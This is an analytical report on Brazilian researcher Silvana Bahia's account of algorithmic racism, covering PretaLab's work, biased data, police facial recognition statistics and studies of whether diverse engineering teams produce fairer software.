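# Silvana Bahia's arguments on algorithmic racism in Brazil

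## Silvana Bahia, PretaLab and the meaning of algorithmic racism

Silvana Bahia, who also goes by Sil Bahia, is a Brazilian communicator and researcher. She co-directs Olabi, a social organisation in Rio de Janeiro, and leads PretaLab, an initiative for Black women in technology. Since at least 2019 she has spoken publicly about algorithmic racism (*racismo algorítmico*), in which automated systems reproduce or worsen racial inequality. She argues that AI systems learn from the records of a racist society, and that the people who build them are too alike to see what they leave out.

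In Brazilian statistics, "Black" (*negra* or *negro*) covers everyone who declares themselves *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown). Together they make up 55.5% of the population, according to Ashoka, an international network that supports social entrepreneurs, so the people Bahia describes as missing from technology belong to the country's majority.

### Olabi and PretaLab

Bahia came to technology from the media. She studied communications, worked as a digital culture intern at a youth agency and then joined the Observatório de Favelas, an organisation that studies Rio's favelas by drawing on residents' knowledge. According to Ashoka, around 2012 she began to notice how technology changes the way people communicate and construct narratives, and then to question inequalities in who uses and produces it. She had no specific training in computing, and her master's degree from the Universidade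 Federal Fluminense (UFF) is in Culture and Territorialities. A speaker biography from Enap, Brazil's national school of public administration, lists her as an associate researcher at the University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence and in a group on the political economy of information at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ). Ashoka made her a fellow in 2024.

Olabi was founded in 2014. Bahia told the journalist Camila Marins in a 2018 interview for Brasil de Fato that its founders wanted to open up access to digital fabrication tools and machines, believing that innovation belongs to anyone with ideas and not only to big research centres. The Rio headquarters is also a makerspace, a shared workshop where people try out anything from carpentry to robotics. Bahia joined in 2016 at Gabriela Agustini's invitation, and the two have managed the organisation together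 since 2017, according to Ashoka's *Gabriela Agustini*.

PretaLab began in 2016 as the Olabi team's plan for a hub where Black women could trade technical knowledge. But the team knew no more than ten Black women in Rio who worked in technology, and when they looked for figures, they found that researchers who counted women in the field seldom broke the numbers down by race. So they decided to do the counting themselves. PretaLab opened on 17 March 2017, with support from the Ford Foundation, and its first tool was a simple online form.

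In the launch essay, Bahia (2017) addressed the form to a wide range of Black and Indigenous women, including software developers, data scientists, social media analysts, digital artists, "garage inventors" and girls who had taught themselves electronics from YouTube. This breadth suited the aim of making people visible. However, PretaLab's database, which Bahia later put at more than 700 women, lists only volunteers and uses a broad definition of technology work, so it does not measure what share of the workforce is Black and female.

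In the essay, she also suggested two reasons why there were so few: access and a lack of role models. Nearly everything in the field is expensive and in English, few policies help Black and Indigenous women enter or stay, and people find it hard to aspire to a job in which they have never seen anyone like themselves.

PretaLab began offering training in 2018. Each cycle lasts two to three months, with seven hours of classes a week for about 70 students in two groups. Ashoka estimates that around 900 women have taken part, and the wider network has more than 1,300 members. From 2020 Bahia developed the educational side with Biamichelle Miranda, a computer scientist and activist from Pará who died in 2022. PretaLab also works with employers. In 2018 it joined the software consultancy ThoughtWorks in Salvador for the company's first recruitment drive open only to Black candidates. Ashoka reports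 that the Black share of ThoughtWorks' professionals then rose from 15% to 38%, and presents this as a success of the partnership. Without a comparison to similar firms over the same years, it is hard to know how much PretaLab contributed to the rise.

### Bahia's texts and talks

Bahia has published little on AI, and some of the documents that carry her name contain few of her words. Two essays are entirely her own. In the launch essay, published on 27 March 2017 in the column #AgoraÉQueSãoElas, she does not mention algorithmic racism, but she already argues that people at the margins of digital technology lose the power to intervene in decisions about the future. Her fullest statement on AI is *Artificial Inteligence & Inclusion* (original spelling), a short article on the CoAct project's website. The article is undated, but Bahia looks back in it to a festival held in Rio in 2022, so she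 wrote it in 2022 or later.

The remaining sources are other people's records of what Bahia said, except for a short tribute to a colleague, published in 2023. The 2018 interview with Marins is the most useful of the early ones. ThoughtWorks' *Enegrecer as narrativas* ("Blackening the narratives"), from the same year, contains notes of a public discussion on race in the media. Bahia has only a few lines in it, including one saying that diversity is an economic matter for companies as well as a social responsibility, because it brings innovation. Gabriela Mattos, a ThoughtWorks developer, is the speaker in the passage on why machines fail Black users, though it is easy to mistake for Bahia's. RioOnWatch's *‘Black Women Shaping the Future’* covers a panel at Olabi on 28 June (no year is given), where Bahia warned that technologies made without all of society represented would only "reproduce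 the status quo".

The definition of algorithmic racism dates from late 2019. Arriaga and Villar (2021) interviewed Bahia for the book chapter *Digital Autonomy and Knowledge Production by Black Brazilian Women* about how communities can keep their autonomy while they depend more and more on data. Around 2022, she commented in Brasil de Fato on a PretaLab report about the technology workforce. The report's line about Brazil remaining hostage to biased technologies is PretaLab's wording rather than Bahia's own, and so is the text of PretaLab's manifesto. In the conference paper *Um manifesto*, Jorge Júnior (2024) reads the manifesto as a call for Black women to appropriate technology.

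The text most likely to mislead is the opening piece, from April 2023, in *TIC, Governança da Internet, Gênero, Raça e Diversidade*, a collection edited by Barbosa, Tresca and Lauschner (2023) for the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). The table of contents credits the piece to Silvana Bahia, but she wrote only the two-page tribute that begins it. The rest consists of talks by Miranda, which Bahia edited, and the opinions in them are Miranda's.

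Later sources are scarce. A short, undated text from Ashoka quotes Bahia, one of its fellows, on the exclusion of Black women from technology. The fifth volume of CGI.br's *TIC, Governança da Internet, Gênero, Raça e Diversidade*, from 2026, acknowledges her early work on its editorial council. No dated talk, podcast or interview from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find under either form of her name. Her known views on AI therefore mostly predate the everyday use of chatbots and AI agents, and it would be a mistake to present them as her views on the systems of 2026.

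### The 2019 definition

Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo, of the media-rights collective Intervozes, quoted Bahia in an article for Brasil de Fato about police facial recognition. She said algorithmic racism occurs "when mathematical or artificial intelligence systems are guided by biased/skewed information" that feeds them and governs how they work. It has many consequences, she said, and perhaps the greatest is a rise in inequality, at a time when machines increasingly mediate people's tastes and politics.

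An algorithm is a set of instructions for carrying out a task. Mattos compared it to a recipe and gave the example of an automatic soap dispenser that releases soap for a white man's hand but not for a Black man's. Its instructions can be as short as "if the sensor picks up enough light from a hand, release soap". Somebody had to decide how much light is enough, and a person who tested the device only on pale hands could easily set the level too high for dark ones.

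In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, developers collect examples, called training data, instead of writing the rule by hand. A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples as closely as possible. Suppose a firm has 1,000 old job applications, half from white and half from Black candidates with similar qualifications, and its recruiters invited 250 of the white candidates to interview but only 125 of the Black ones. A model trained to predict the recruiters' choices will tend to give white candidates a 50% chance of an interview and Black candidates 25%. Deleting the column for race may not help much, because neighbourhood and school can contain much of the same information. The model is correct by the developers' standard because it predicts what the recruiters did.

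Bahia has roughly this situation in mind, but her phrase "mathematical" systems also covers fixed scoring formulas that don't learn from data. If a bank multiplies income by one number and years at an address by another, and the records it uses are skewed, the result also falls under her definition.

"Information" is also a broad term. Bahia told Hercog and Melo that algorithms are instructions that consult databases to act, which suggests that she means both the records a system looks up while it runs and the examples it learned from. In facial recognition, the examples are the photographs used to train the software to compare faces, and the records are the police list of wanted people against which it compares them. Either can be skewed without the other. Bahia does not distinguish between them, but anyone who wanted to repair a system would need to.

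She also said that algorithms deal in probabilities, and that people hand decisions over to machines without taking this into account. In the invented firm, 25% is only an estimate. It becomes a rejection when somebody decides not to interview anyone under 40%, and that decision is not part of the data.

The definition is also narrower than everyday use of the term because it always attributes the greater inequality to skewed information. If a police force bought a perfectly accurate system and pointed its cameras only at Black neighbourhoods, many people would call the outcome algorithmic racism, even though the data could be free of errors. Other Brazilian writers, including Tarcízio Silva, set the term's scope differently. In the interview *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, he discusses how digital systems deepen racial inequality while appearing technically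 neutral.

The definition does not require a prejudiced programmer. This fits with the idea of structural racism, which treats racism as the normal working of a society's institutions rather than a series of isolated acts by bigots. The ThoughtWorks notes quote a passage saying that racism is not abnormal, that it runs through every area from the economy to politics, and that institutions reproduce it but are not its origin. The notes attribute the passage to the nineteenth-century abolitionist Luiz Gama and name him as the author of a book on structural racism, but the jurist Silvio Almeida wrote that book.

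Bahia writes that calling racism and machismo structural means that they are "the rule, not the exception". She applied this idea to jobs when she commented on PretaLab's workforce report, describing the scarcity of Black women in technology as a structural inequality that did not begin in the technology sector.

This explanation strengthens her definition. If racist decisions are the rule rather than the exception, even correctly kept records from schools, employers, banks and police forces contain the inequality, so deleting the bad entries from a dataset may leave no unaffected data to train on. Calling racism structural does not establish that every dataset is equally skewed or that every system will do harm. Those questions have to be judged for each system.

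### Data and makers

Bahia makes her argument about data most fully in the CoAct article, where she credits much of it to Safiya Noble, a professor in Los Angeles known for work on bias in search engines. Noble said at the Rio festival in 2022 that people use AI to predict the future, but that AI depends on data, which carry cultural values. When the data reflect racist, classist and sexist views, the predictions extend an oppressive past. Bahia asks how anyone can use data from this past and present to create a future that fits everyone.

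Bahia told Marins in 2018 that no technology is neutral, because every technology carries the world view and culture of the people who create it. In 2019 she applied this to algorithms, arguing that without diversity among the people who produce technology, algorithms will fail to consider many aspects of life and will reinforce others. As a remedy she proposes *protagonismo*, meaning that Black women, people from the urban peripheries and non-binary people should create technology and make decisions about it. In the CoAct article she warns against treating them merely as a "target audience".

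Bahia sounds more confident about this remedy in some accounts than in others. Speaking to Marins, she asked what might change if Black, trans or disabled people developed the technology, and added that Olabi still had more questions than answers. Ashoka's profile reports a much stronger claim, a prediction that the presence of Black women in the sector "leads to the production of prejudice-aware technologies".

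The 2019 definition of algorithmic racism includes only the argument about data. The same article mentions the people who build the technology a few lines later, but Bahia does not explain how the two connect. The obvious link is that these people choose the data, decide what to test and on whom, and judge when a product is good enough to release. But the makeup of a team does not always determine the data it uses. A team of white men could collect better data because a regulator required it, and a team of Black women could be given the same police records as everyone else and have no authority to refuse them. PretaLab's training and recruitment work brings more Black women into these teams, so its effect on algorithmic racism depends on how much power they have over the data.

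## Biased data, image errors and facial recognition

### Records of the past

Largely following Noble, Bahia argues that AI systems learn patterns from historical records that contain racist, classist and sexist judgements, so their predictions reproduce those judgements. She adds that training a system to recognise patterns often leads to exclusion rather than inclusion.

The first step is true of machine learning by definition, but the second depends on the records. An arrest record reflects a police officer's decision about whom to stop, whereas a set of face photographs reflects somebody's choice of whose faces to photograph.

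Policing offers a simple example of how the third step can happen. Suppose the residents of two neighbourhoods commit the same number of crimes, but last year the police sent twice as many patrols to one of them and made 100 arrests there, against 50 in the other. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to past arrests will repeat the two-to-one split, and next year's records will again show 100 and 50. Nobody could spot the mistake from the new data, because the number of arrests in each neighbourhood depends on how many patrols the police send there.

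In their 2019 article for Brasil de Fato, Hercog and Melo report Bahia's view that algorithmic racism both reproduces and intensifies the racism in society. The program in this example only reproduces it. If the police sent every patrol to the neighbourhood with more arrests, the next count would be 150 to zero, a wider gap than before. So whether a prediction worsens inequality depends partly on how an institution uses it, which the three steps leave out.

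Other Brazilian researchers also place the fault in the data. In an article on bias in facial recognition, Lisboa, Passos and Ferreira follow the American writer Cathy O'Neil in holding that an algorithm's structure is not racist in itself, and that the racism comes from data that record past discrimination. Almeida and Souza (2025), in *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, trace much of the bias to a lack of diversity in training databases. Such databases can leave some people out almost entirely, which is a different fault from recording unfair decisions about them.

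Almeida and Souza's online advertising example fits the first fault better. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that advertisements for arrest records appeared more often beside searches for names common among Black Americans. The advertising system may have learned from users' clicks, in which case it was repeating the public's prejudices. Most of the well-known image errors look more like the second fault.

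### Errors in recognising faces

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of young Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and later stopped the app from using the label, which hid the error without improving the recognition. The cause is uncertain because Google did not publish its training data. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in that data is a more plausible explanation than old records in which someone had used the same insult.

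Hercog and Melo include the incident in a list they took from a timeline by Tarcízio Silva. Bahia does not mention it in her essays or in the remarks they quote. She also does not mention *Gender Shades* there, although Brazilian writers on the subject often cite that 2018 study.

For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries so that the test set would include enough dark-skinned women. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

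These figures measure how often the software guessed a person's gender wrongly, though Brasil de Fato later described them as failures to identify Black women and white men. Police software instead decides whether two photographs show the same person. The study is good evidence that companies sold face software that worked far worse for Black women, but it does not estimate how often a police camera confuses one Black woman with another.

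The gap in guessing gender also turned out to be fixable. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the same companies' programs in a 2019 study, the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Face++, though it was still 17% at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, got the gender of 31% of these women wrong.

O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) cites international research in which error rates for matching identities were, in some cases, 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same range for false matches in 2019, but it could not detect such a gap with some of the most accurate programs for searching a database.

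More recent results are also mixed. In December 2025 the British government released tests of the software that police use to search their national database of photographs. With a low threshold for declaring a match, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Pablo Nunes, a political scientist, coordinates the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC), which has tracked police use of the technology since 2019. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a September 2025 presentation to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, he wrote that studies from that year show bias persisting as the technology advances, but he did not name them.

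Some facial recognition programs now have only small gaps in accuracy between groups, but this is not the norm, so a buyer has to test the specific product at the threshold it will use. Rio's military police use software from the Russian company NTechLab. Its products came nineteenth out of about 400 companies in NIST's 2025 ranking, according to Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) in *Reconhecimento Facial*. That ranking measures overall accuracy, and a program can rank high even if most of its few errors affect one group.

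### Probabilities at a festival

Bahia's remark that algorithms work with probabilities, not certainties, applies directly to facial recognition. The software compares a face on camera with photographs of wanted people and calculates how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, it sends an alert. A high threshold misses wanted people who have aged or turned their heads, while a low one produces more alerts about people who aren't on the list. Rio's military police set theirs at 77%. *Relatório de Transparência Smart Sampa*, the São Paulo city government's first public report on its system, lists a higher similarity requirement first among the improvements.

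Hercog and Melo report on an early trial at a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, in the state of Bahia, where cameras captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people. The system sent 903 alerts, which led police to serve 18 warrants and arrest 15 people. Hercog and Melo calculate that more than 96% of the alerts resulted in no action, apparently by adding the warrants and arrests together. If the 15 arrests came from the 18 warrants, the share is 98%.

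In the worst case, all the other 885 alerts were mistakes. The software would then have wrongly flagged 0.07% of the 1.3 million faces and correctly ignored nearly everyone else, making it more than 99.9% accurate overall. But an officer who received an alert would have had only a 2% chance of finding someone with a warrant.

The two figures are compatible because wanted people are rare. If there were only 18 in the crowd, that is about one person in 72,000, while the software wrongly flagged about one face in 1,500. Even a program with a tenth of the errors would have sent about 89 false alerts alongside the 18 correct ones, so five in six would still have been wrong. Bahia said that people delegate decisions to machines without taking probability into account, and these numbers show why that matters.

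The worst case almost certainly overstates the software's errors, though, because an alert without an arrest does not prove a false match. Ferreira and colleagues, four members of Rio's military police, tracked the outcomes of 1,312 alerts in the centre of Rio in 2024. In 753 cases officers never found the person, often because the alert reached them too late or the camera was close to public transport. Another 58 alerts had no usable image. Officers stopped the remaining 501 people and arrested 248. They released eight under a law that restricts arrests around elections.

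The other 245 stops were mistakes of two kinds. In 106, the software picked out the wrong person. In 139, it correctly identified someone on the list, but there was no open warrant, which the authors attribute to inconsistent databases. A better algorithm could have prevented only the first kind. In terms of Bahia's definition, the false matches may come from skewed training examples, poor photographs or a low threshold, while the stops without an open warrant come from faulty records that the system looks up.

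### The 151 arrests

The best-known Brazilian figure on race and facial recognition also comes from 2019. The Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network that monitors violence and policing, counted 151 people arrested using the technology in four states. Among those whose race was recorded or whose picture was available, 90.5% were Black.

Nunes told Brasil de Fato that the network gathered cases from the press and from police forces' own channels because governments published no such data. The state of Bahia accounted for 51.7% of the arrests and Rio de Janeiro for 37.1%, with the rest in Santa Catarina and Paraíba. Drug trafficking and robbery were the most common grounds, at 24% each.

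Hercog and Melo do not give the number of people whose race was known. It cannot have been all 151, since no whole number out of 151 comes to 90.5%. Nineteen out of 21 does, as does 38 out of 42. A group of that size could still show a large disparity, but the network did not pick it at random, since it includes only people whom a reporter or a police press office chose to describe or to show in a photograph.

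The national population, which is 55.5% Black, is also too low a baseline for this figure, because more than half the arrests were in the state of Bahia, where the 2022 census puts the share at about 80%. The prison population is a better comparison. In *Eu conheço esse rosto*, Fonseca, Rosa and colleagues (2025) cite federal prison data for the same four states in the first half of 2019, when 66,419 of 108,395 people, or 61%, were Black. They present these as people detained through facial recognition, which can't be right, because researchers could find only 151 such arrests that year. The total is probably the four states' whole prison population.

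If so, Black people made up a much larger share of the facial recognition arrests than of prisoners. The ideal comparison would be with the people on the lists that police loaded into the cameras, but Nunes said state governments had not answered the network's questions about their databases.

Even with that comparison, no one could tell from the share alone whether the software was at fault. A program might scan a crowd of a million people, half Black and half white, none of them wanted. If it wrongly flags one white face in 10,000 and one Black face in 1,000, it will send 50 alerts about white people and 500 about Black people, so 91% of those it flags will be Black. A program that never makes a mistake would produce the same share if 91% of the names on the police list belonged to Black people and it found everyone on the list. Better software would fix the problem in the first case, but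 in the second it would only help the police work through the list faster.

The second explanation probably accounts for more of the 151. Officers who check documents properly should release people the software has misidentified, so most false matches should not be counted as arrests. Nunes's reading was similar. He said the technology speeds up a criminal justice system that has long penalised Black people more than white people, and he pointed to its focus on small-time drug dealers.

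People can also produce such a disparity without software. In photographic identification, a witness picks a suspect from a set of pictures. Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2021 figure from Brazil's public defenders, who found that 83% of those wrongly jailed after this procedure were Black.

The 90.5% is weak evidence for the narrower claim in Bahia's definition, that skewed information inside the system causes the inequality. It supports that claim only if "information" includes the list of wanted people and biased policing produced that list. None of this makes the 90.5% harmless, and Hercog and Melo may well be right that facial recognition renews an old racism in policing.

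The figure also dates from 2019. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives CESeC's later total for that year as 184 arrests, again with Black people making up more than 90%. Ashoka repeats the share without a year in its profile of Bahia, and Bonde's *Levantamento aponta que 90% dos presos por reconhecimento facial são negros* still reported about 90% in November 2026. Both probably rely on the 2019 count, which covers the technology's first year of use in Brazil, before it spread across the country.

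### Use and mistakes since 2019

CESeC counted 509 arrests from 2019 to 2022, though Nunes said the real number was much higher. Around that time, CESeC knew of 195 facial recognition projects in public security. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey with the federal public defenders' office, counted 337 active projects that could monitor 81 million people. By September 2025, Nunes put the figures at 442 projects and 87 million people.

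Counts of mistakes are much less complete. CESeC found 24 reported cases of failure between 2019 and April 2025, according to The Brasilians. These are only the cases that became public, so dividing them by the number of arrests would not give a reliable error rate. In Rio's centre alone, officers stopped 106 people by mistake in one year.

O Jacaré quotes a more alarming claim, that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil resulted in mistaken identifications. Such a figure could come from counting every stop without an arrest as a misidentification. In the Rio data, 253 of the 501 stops, just over half, ended without an arrest, but only 106, or 21%, were misidentifications. It is unclear whether the national claim makes this error, so it should be checked before it is repeated.

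The same difficulty affects the figures for São Paulo's Smart Sampa system, the largest in Latin America. AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) reports that the system had 40,000 cameras and had caught 3,000 fugitives by March 2026. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* reports 50,000 cameras and 3,629 fugitives by October.

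According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), identification errors led police to release more than 8% of detained people. The city government gives three reasons for releasing people after taking them to a police station: a warrant not cleared from the national database, an inconsistency in someone's records, and a facial recognition error. Only the last is a face-matching error, but the 8% figure may include all three.

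Coutinho (2026) reported in *Reconhecimento facial já ajudou a prender 40 foragidos de outros estados* that 104 facial recognition alerts in Espírito Santo in 2026 had helped police arrest 40 fugitives from other states by August. That is far more arrests per alert than in Feira de Santana, though forces may count alerts differently, since in Rio an operator reviews each one before passing it on.

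Ferreira and colleagues make the strongest case for police use of facial recognition. In central Rio, one in two stops after an alert led to an arrest, compared with one in 618 ordinary stops by a local patrol programme, and they argue that the technology leaves less room for an officer's hunches. If it replaced ordinary stops, far fewer innocent people would have to show their papers, and many of those who benefited could be Black. However, patrols stop people for many reasons besides looking for fugitives, and the study does not show that ordinary stops became less frequent. About three fifths of the arrests were for unpaid child support. Ferreira and colleagues also argue that releasing a wrongly flagged person on the spot cancels any violation of rights, which is hard to accept when the police had stopped 106 people for no good reason.

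These sources don't break down the mistakes by race. The Rio database had a field for *heteroatribuição*, which normally means a person's race as judged by someone else, but Ferreira and colleagues report no results from it. Miguel (2026) wrote in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* that nobody knows whether São Paulo's system reproduces the police's racist logic, because it is a "black box". If police forces published separate figures for false matches and missing warrants, each broken down by race, anyone could work out how much of the harm to Black people comes from the software and how much from the records.

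### Accurate data and the wrong target

Ashoka's profile of Bahia cites one more example, a 2019 study of an algorithm in American health care. Ashoka chose the example, and it fits Bahia's definition less well than it first appears.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that hospitals used to identify patients who would benefit from extra care. It gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores received the extra care. The developers had left race out of the data, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

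This happened because the developers trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost, although they wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The program learned this pattern correctly and gave Black patients lower scores.

The cost data were accurate and would have been good data for predicting bills, though they can be called skewed because unequal access to care shaped them. Bahia's view of structural racism leads naturally to that reading. Adding more Black patients to the training set would not have helped, because the program would have learned the same pattern from more people. The patients' records already contained the information the program needed, but the developers had chosen the wrong column to predict. When the researchers worked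 with the company on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

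## Who builds the technology, and whether it changes the result

The hospital program went wrong because its developers chose to predict cost. A team that included more people who had struggled to get medical care might have questioned that choice. Bahia's argument about makers rests on this possibility, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People make technologies and build their own assumptions into them.
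2. In Brazil, most of those people are white men.
3. Teams with other experiences would notice what these men miss.
4. So Black women should build AI and not only use it.

In the 2018 interview with Brasil de Fato, Bahia asked how Black women could be fully understood if they only used things made by white, middle-class men. She mostly leaves the third step implicit, but Mattos stated it in the ThoughtWorks notes, saying that if Black people had been programming or testing, they would have seen the fault before the product reached anyone. The conclusion comes from the CoAct article, in which Bahia asks readers to imagine an AI built by Black people, women and people from the peripheries, and "not only consumed by these audiences".

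Bahia expects that having more Black women build technology will lead to fairer systems, fairer access to jobs and power, and new ideas. She rarely separates these three benefits, though each needs different evidence. Payroll records can show that Black women are missing from the industry, but showing that their presence makes systems fairer requires comparing what different teams produce.

### Protagonism

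In her tribute to Miranda, in the collection edited by Barbosa and colleagues, Bahia says PretaLab's mission is to work for the *protagonismo* of Black women in technology and innovation. The same word appears in the title of a 2024 book chapter she co-wrote with Roza, Aragaki and others, *Um chamado à ação diante da urgência do protagonismo das mulheres negras* ("A call to action on the urgency of Black women's protagonism").

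Bahia argues for protagonism rather than treating Black women as a target audience. Suppose a bank notices that few Black women use its loan app. If it treats them as a target audience, it will find out what puts them off and change the advertising or the layout, but it can still keep a formula that gives applicants from favelas lower scores. Under protagonism, Black women would help decide what goes into the formula. Bahia writes that new narratives need new narrators, and that the thing to transform is the "set of underlying cultural parameters".

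Mattos said that journalists call a Black person to discuss racist algorithms but a white man to explain how an algorithm works.

Bahia has a very broad idea of what it means to make technology. According to Fórum da Internet no Brasil's *Mulheres Negras e Tecnologia* (2017), the notes of a panel in Rio, she counted drumming and embroidery as technologies and said that people should be able to change a technology and give it new meaning. This definition includes women who have never thought of themselves as technical, as Bahia said she hadn't. But it also makes the goal less clear, since a woman who combines embroidery with 3D printing controls her own work but has no say over the bank's formula. A junior programmer who writes code to someone else's specification has no say over it either.

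### Access and role models

In her 2017 launch essay, Bahia named lack of access and lack of role models as the two obstacles. She was writing partly from experience, as the daughter and granddaughter of domestic workers. In 2018 she added that studying is a privilege in Brazil, where "class has a colour".

PretaLab has tried to improve access and provide role models. It recruits students from low-income communities for its courses. Ashoka reports that ThoughtWorks introduced classes in Portuguese for new Black employees and that Google began selecting technology interns in Brazil in Portuguese instead of English. PretaLab also collects data to press for better policies. To provide role models, it planned ten online videos about women in the field and chose Black professionals as teachers.

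By 2022 Bahia was also stressing what happens after hiring. She told Brasil de Fato that there is no single solution and that companies have to create a healthy environment for people outside the "homogeneous group of white, cisgender men". PretaLab's network offers sessions with Black psychologists on racism at work and burnout.

Education figures support the emphasis on access. Vianna reports in *População negra está sub-representada em cursos superiores de tecnologia* that Black people were 56% of Brazil's population in 2020, 36% of all graduates and 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The gap in these fields is therefore 24 percentage points, compared with 20 across higher education as a whole. Around one graduate in six did not declare a race, so the real gaps may be smaller.

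For Black women, the choice of subject matters much more. According to Jorge Júnior's summary of PretaLab's 2022 study, they made up almost 28% of the population but only 3% of computer engineering students. Something about computing in particular keeps out either Black women or women in general. A lack of role models is plausibly part of the reason, though these figures can't confirm it.

It is also unclear how well PretaLab's remedies work. Ashoka's estimate of 900 women trained doesn't include how many got jobs afterward. Ashoka acknowledges that the network's impact is hard to measure fully, and says Bahia tracks individual cases of change in participants' workplaces.

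### Counting the makers

According to the Fórum da Internet no Brasil notes, PretaLab's mapping had found 40 independent technology projects across Brazil by November 2017. Because the mapping was a list of volunteers, it could not show the makeup of the workforce.

PretaLab and ThoughtWorks ran #QuemCodaBR ("Who codes, Brazil"), a 2019 survey of people working in technology. Vieira (2021), in *Mulheres negras no campo das tecnologias de informação*, reports that 68% of respondents were men and 31.5% women, and that 58.3% were white and 36.9% Black. Brasil de Fato reports that women made up less than 20% of teams and that one in three respondents had no Black colleague on their team. Neither account gives the number of respondents or explains how the organisers found them. Women made up a larger share of respondents than of teams, which suggests that they were keener to answer than men, and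 Black professionals may have been too.

The one-in-three figure is far higher than random assignment would produce. If 36.9% of technology workers were Black and companies assigned workers to teams at random, someone with five teammates would have about a 10% chance of having no Black teammate. Either Black professionals are concentrated in certain teams or the survey overstates their share of the workforce.

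The largest count comes from Brasscom, the trade association for information and communication technology (ICT) companies. Its *Relatório de Diversidade 2025* (2026) uses government employment records covering 1.24 million employees in December 2025. White men were 32% of them, Black men 20%, white women 20% and Black women 13%, while 14% had no race on record. The number of Black women grew by about 6.5% that year. Brasscom reports 14.8% because it added the separate growth rates for *preta* and *parda* women together.

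Two years earlier, Brasscom's *Relatório de Diversidade no Setor TIC* (2023) put Black women at 11.6%. Part of the increase since then may come from better records, because the share of employees with no declared race fell from 18.5% to 14%. Brasscom counts every occupation in an ICT company, from call-centre workers to programmers, but its records leave out freelancers and people who work through their own companies. In ICT operations and research and development (R&D), the category closest to the people who build the technology, 34% of those with a recorded race were Black in 2025, up from 31% in 2019.

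Bahia's premise needs a correction. The industry is mostly white and mostly male, but white men are only about a third of its employees. They are probably a majority of its directors and managers. Of those with a recorded race, 82% are white, and 65% of all directors and managers are men. If race and gender were unrelated at that level, 53% would be white men. Directors and managers have more say than programmers over what a company builds, so the corrected premise may be enough for her argument.

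The Brasscom figures can also be roughly compared with those for ThoughtWorks, where Ashoka reports that the Black share of professionals rose from 15% to 38%. ThoughtWorks started well below the 31% in operations and R&D and finished slightly above the 34%, so it probably did something its competitors did not. PretaLab's part in that is unclear, and Ashoka gives no dates for the 15% and 38% figures.

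### An experiment with 400 engineers

Few researchers have tested whether a program's fairness depends on who writes it. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, still saw a significant gap in knowledge of how programmers' personal characteristics affect their design choices. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test. In this field experiment, about 400 machine learning engineers each had to write a program that predicted people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then used every program to predict the ability of 20,000 new people whose real test scores they knew.

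The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative training data. The other three received skewed data, in which the people included were not typical of the population. One of these was the control group, another was also reminded that algorithms can be biased, and the third got both the reminder and a short guide to correcting the skew. To check for discrimination, they also compared predictions for applicants who were identical except for gender.

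Most of the bias came from the training data. Representative data reduced it, and a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. The guide helped those who understood it, though most did not follow it. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code.

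For gender, this is some evidence for Bahia's argument about data and against her argument about makers. It provides very little evidence about race.

Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, or about five per group. The paired applicants differed only in gender, so comparing them could not have detected racial discrimination.

The design also leaves out choices that matter to Bahia's argument. The researchers had already chosen the data and what to predict, so the engineers could not collect better records or question whether a maths score was the right target, even though the choice of target caused the harm in the hospital case.

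One result does favour mixed teams. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, because two men's errors tended to be similar. Suppose two programs are each typically off by 10 points. If they always make the same errors, their average is also off by 10. If their errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the typical error falls to 10/√2, or about 7.

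Averaging two programs' scores can't remove an error they share. If both underrate Black applicants by five points, so does their average. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, is misleading because individual engineers from every demographic group were about equally biased.

### Which problems a team looks for

A defender of Bahia could reply that the makeup of a team matters most before anyone trains a model, when its members decide what to build and what to check. *Gender Shades* fits this reply. According to the ThoughtWorks notes, Buolamwini, who is Black, could test her own face-recognition project only by wearing a white mask. She went on to measure the problem in commercial products. Tarcízio Silva told Sesc São Paulo (2019) that many of the major cases and studies on technology and society came from people in minoritised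 groups, including Bahia, Noble and Gebru.

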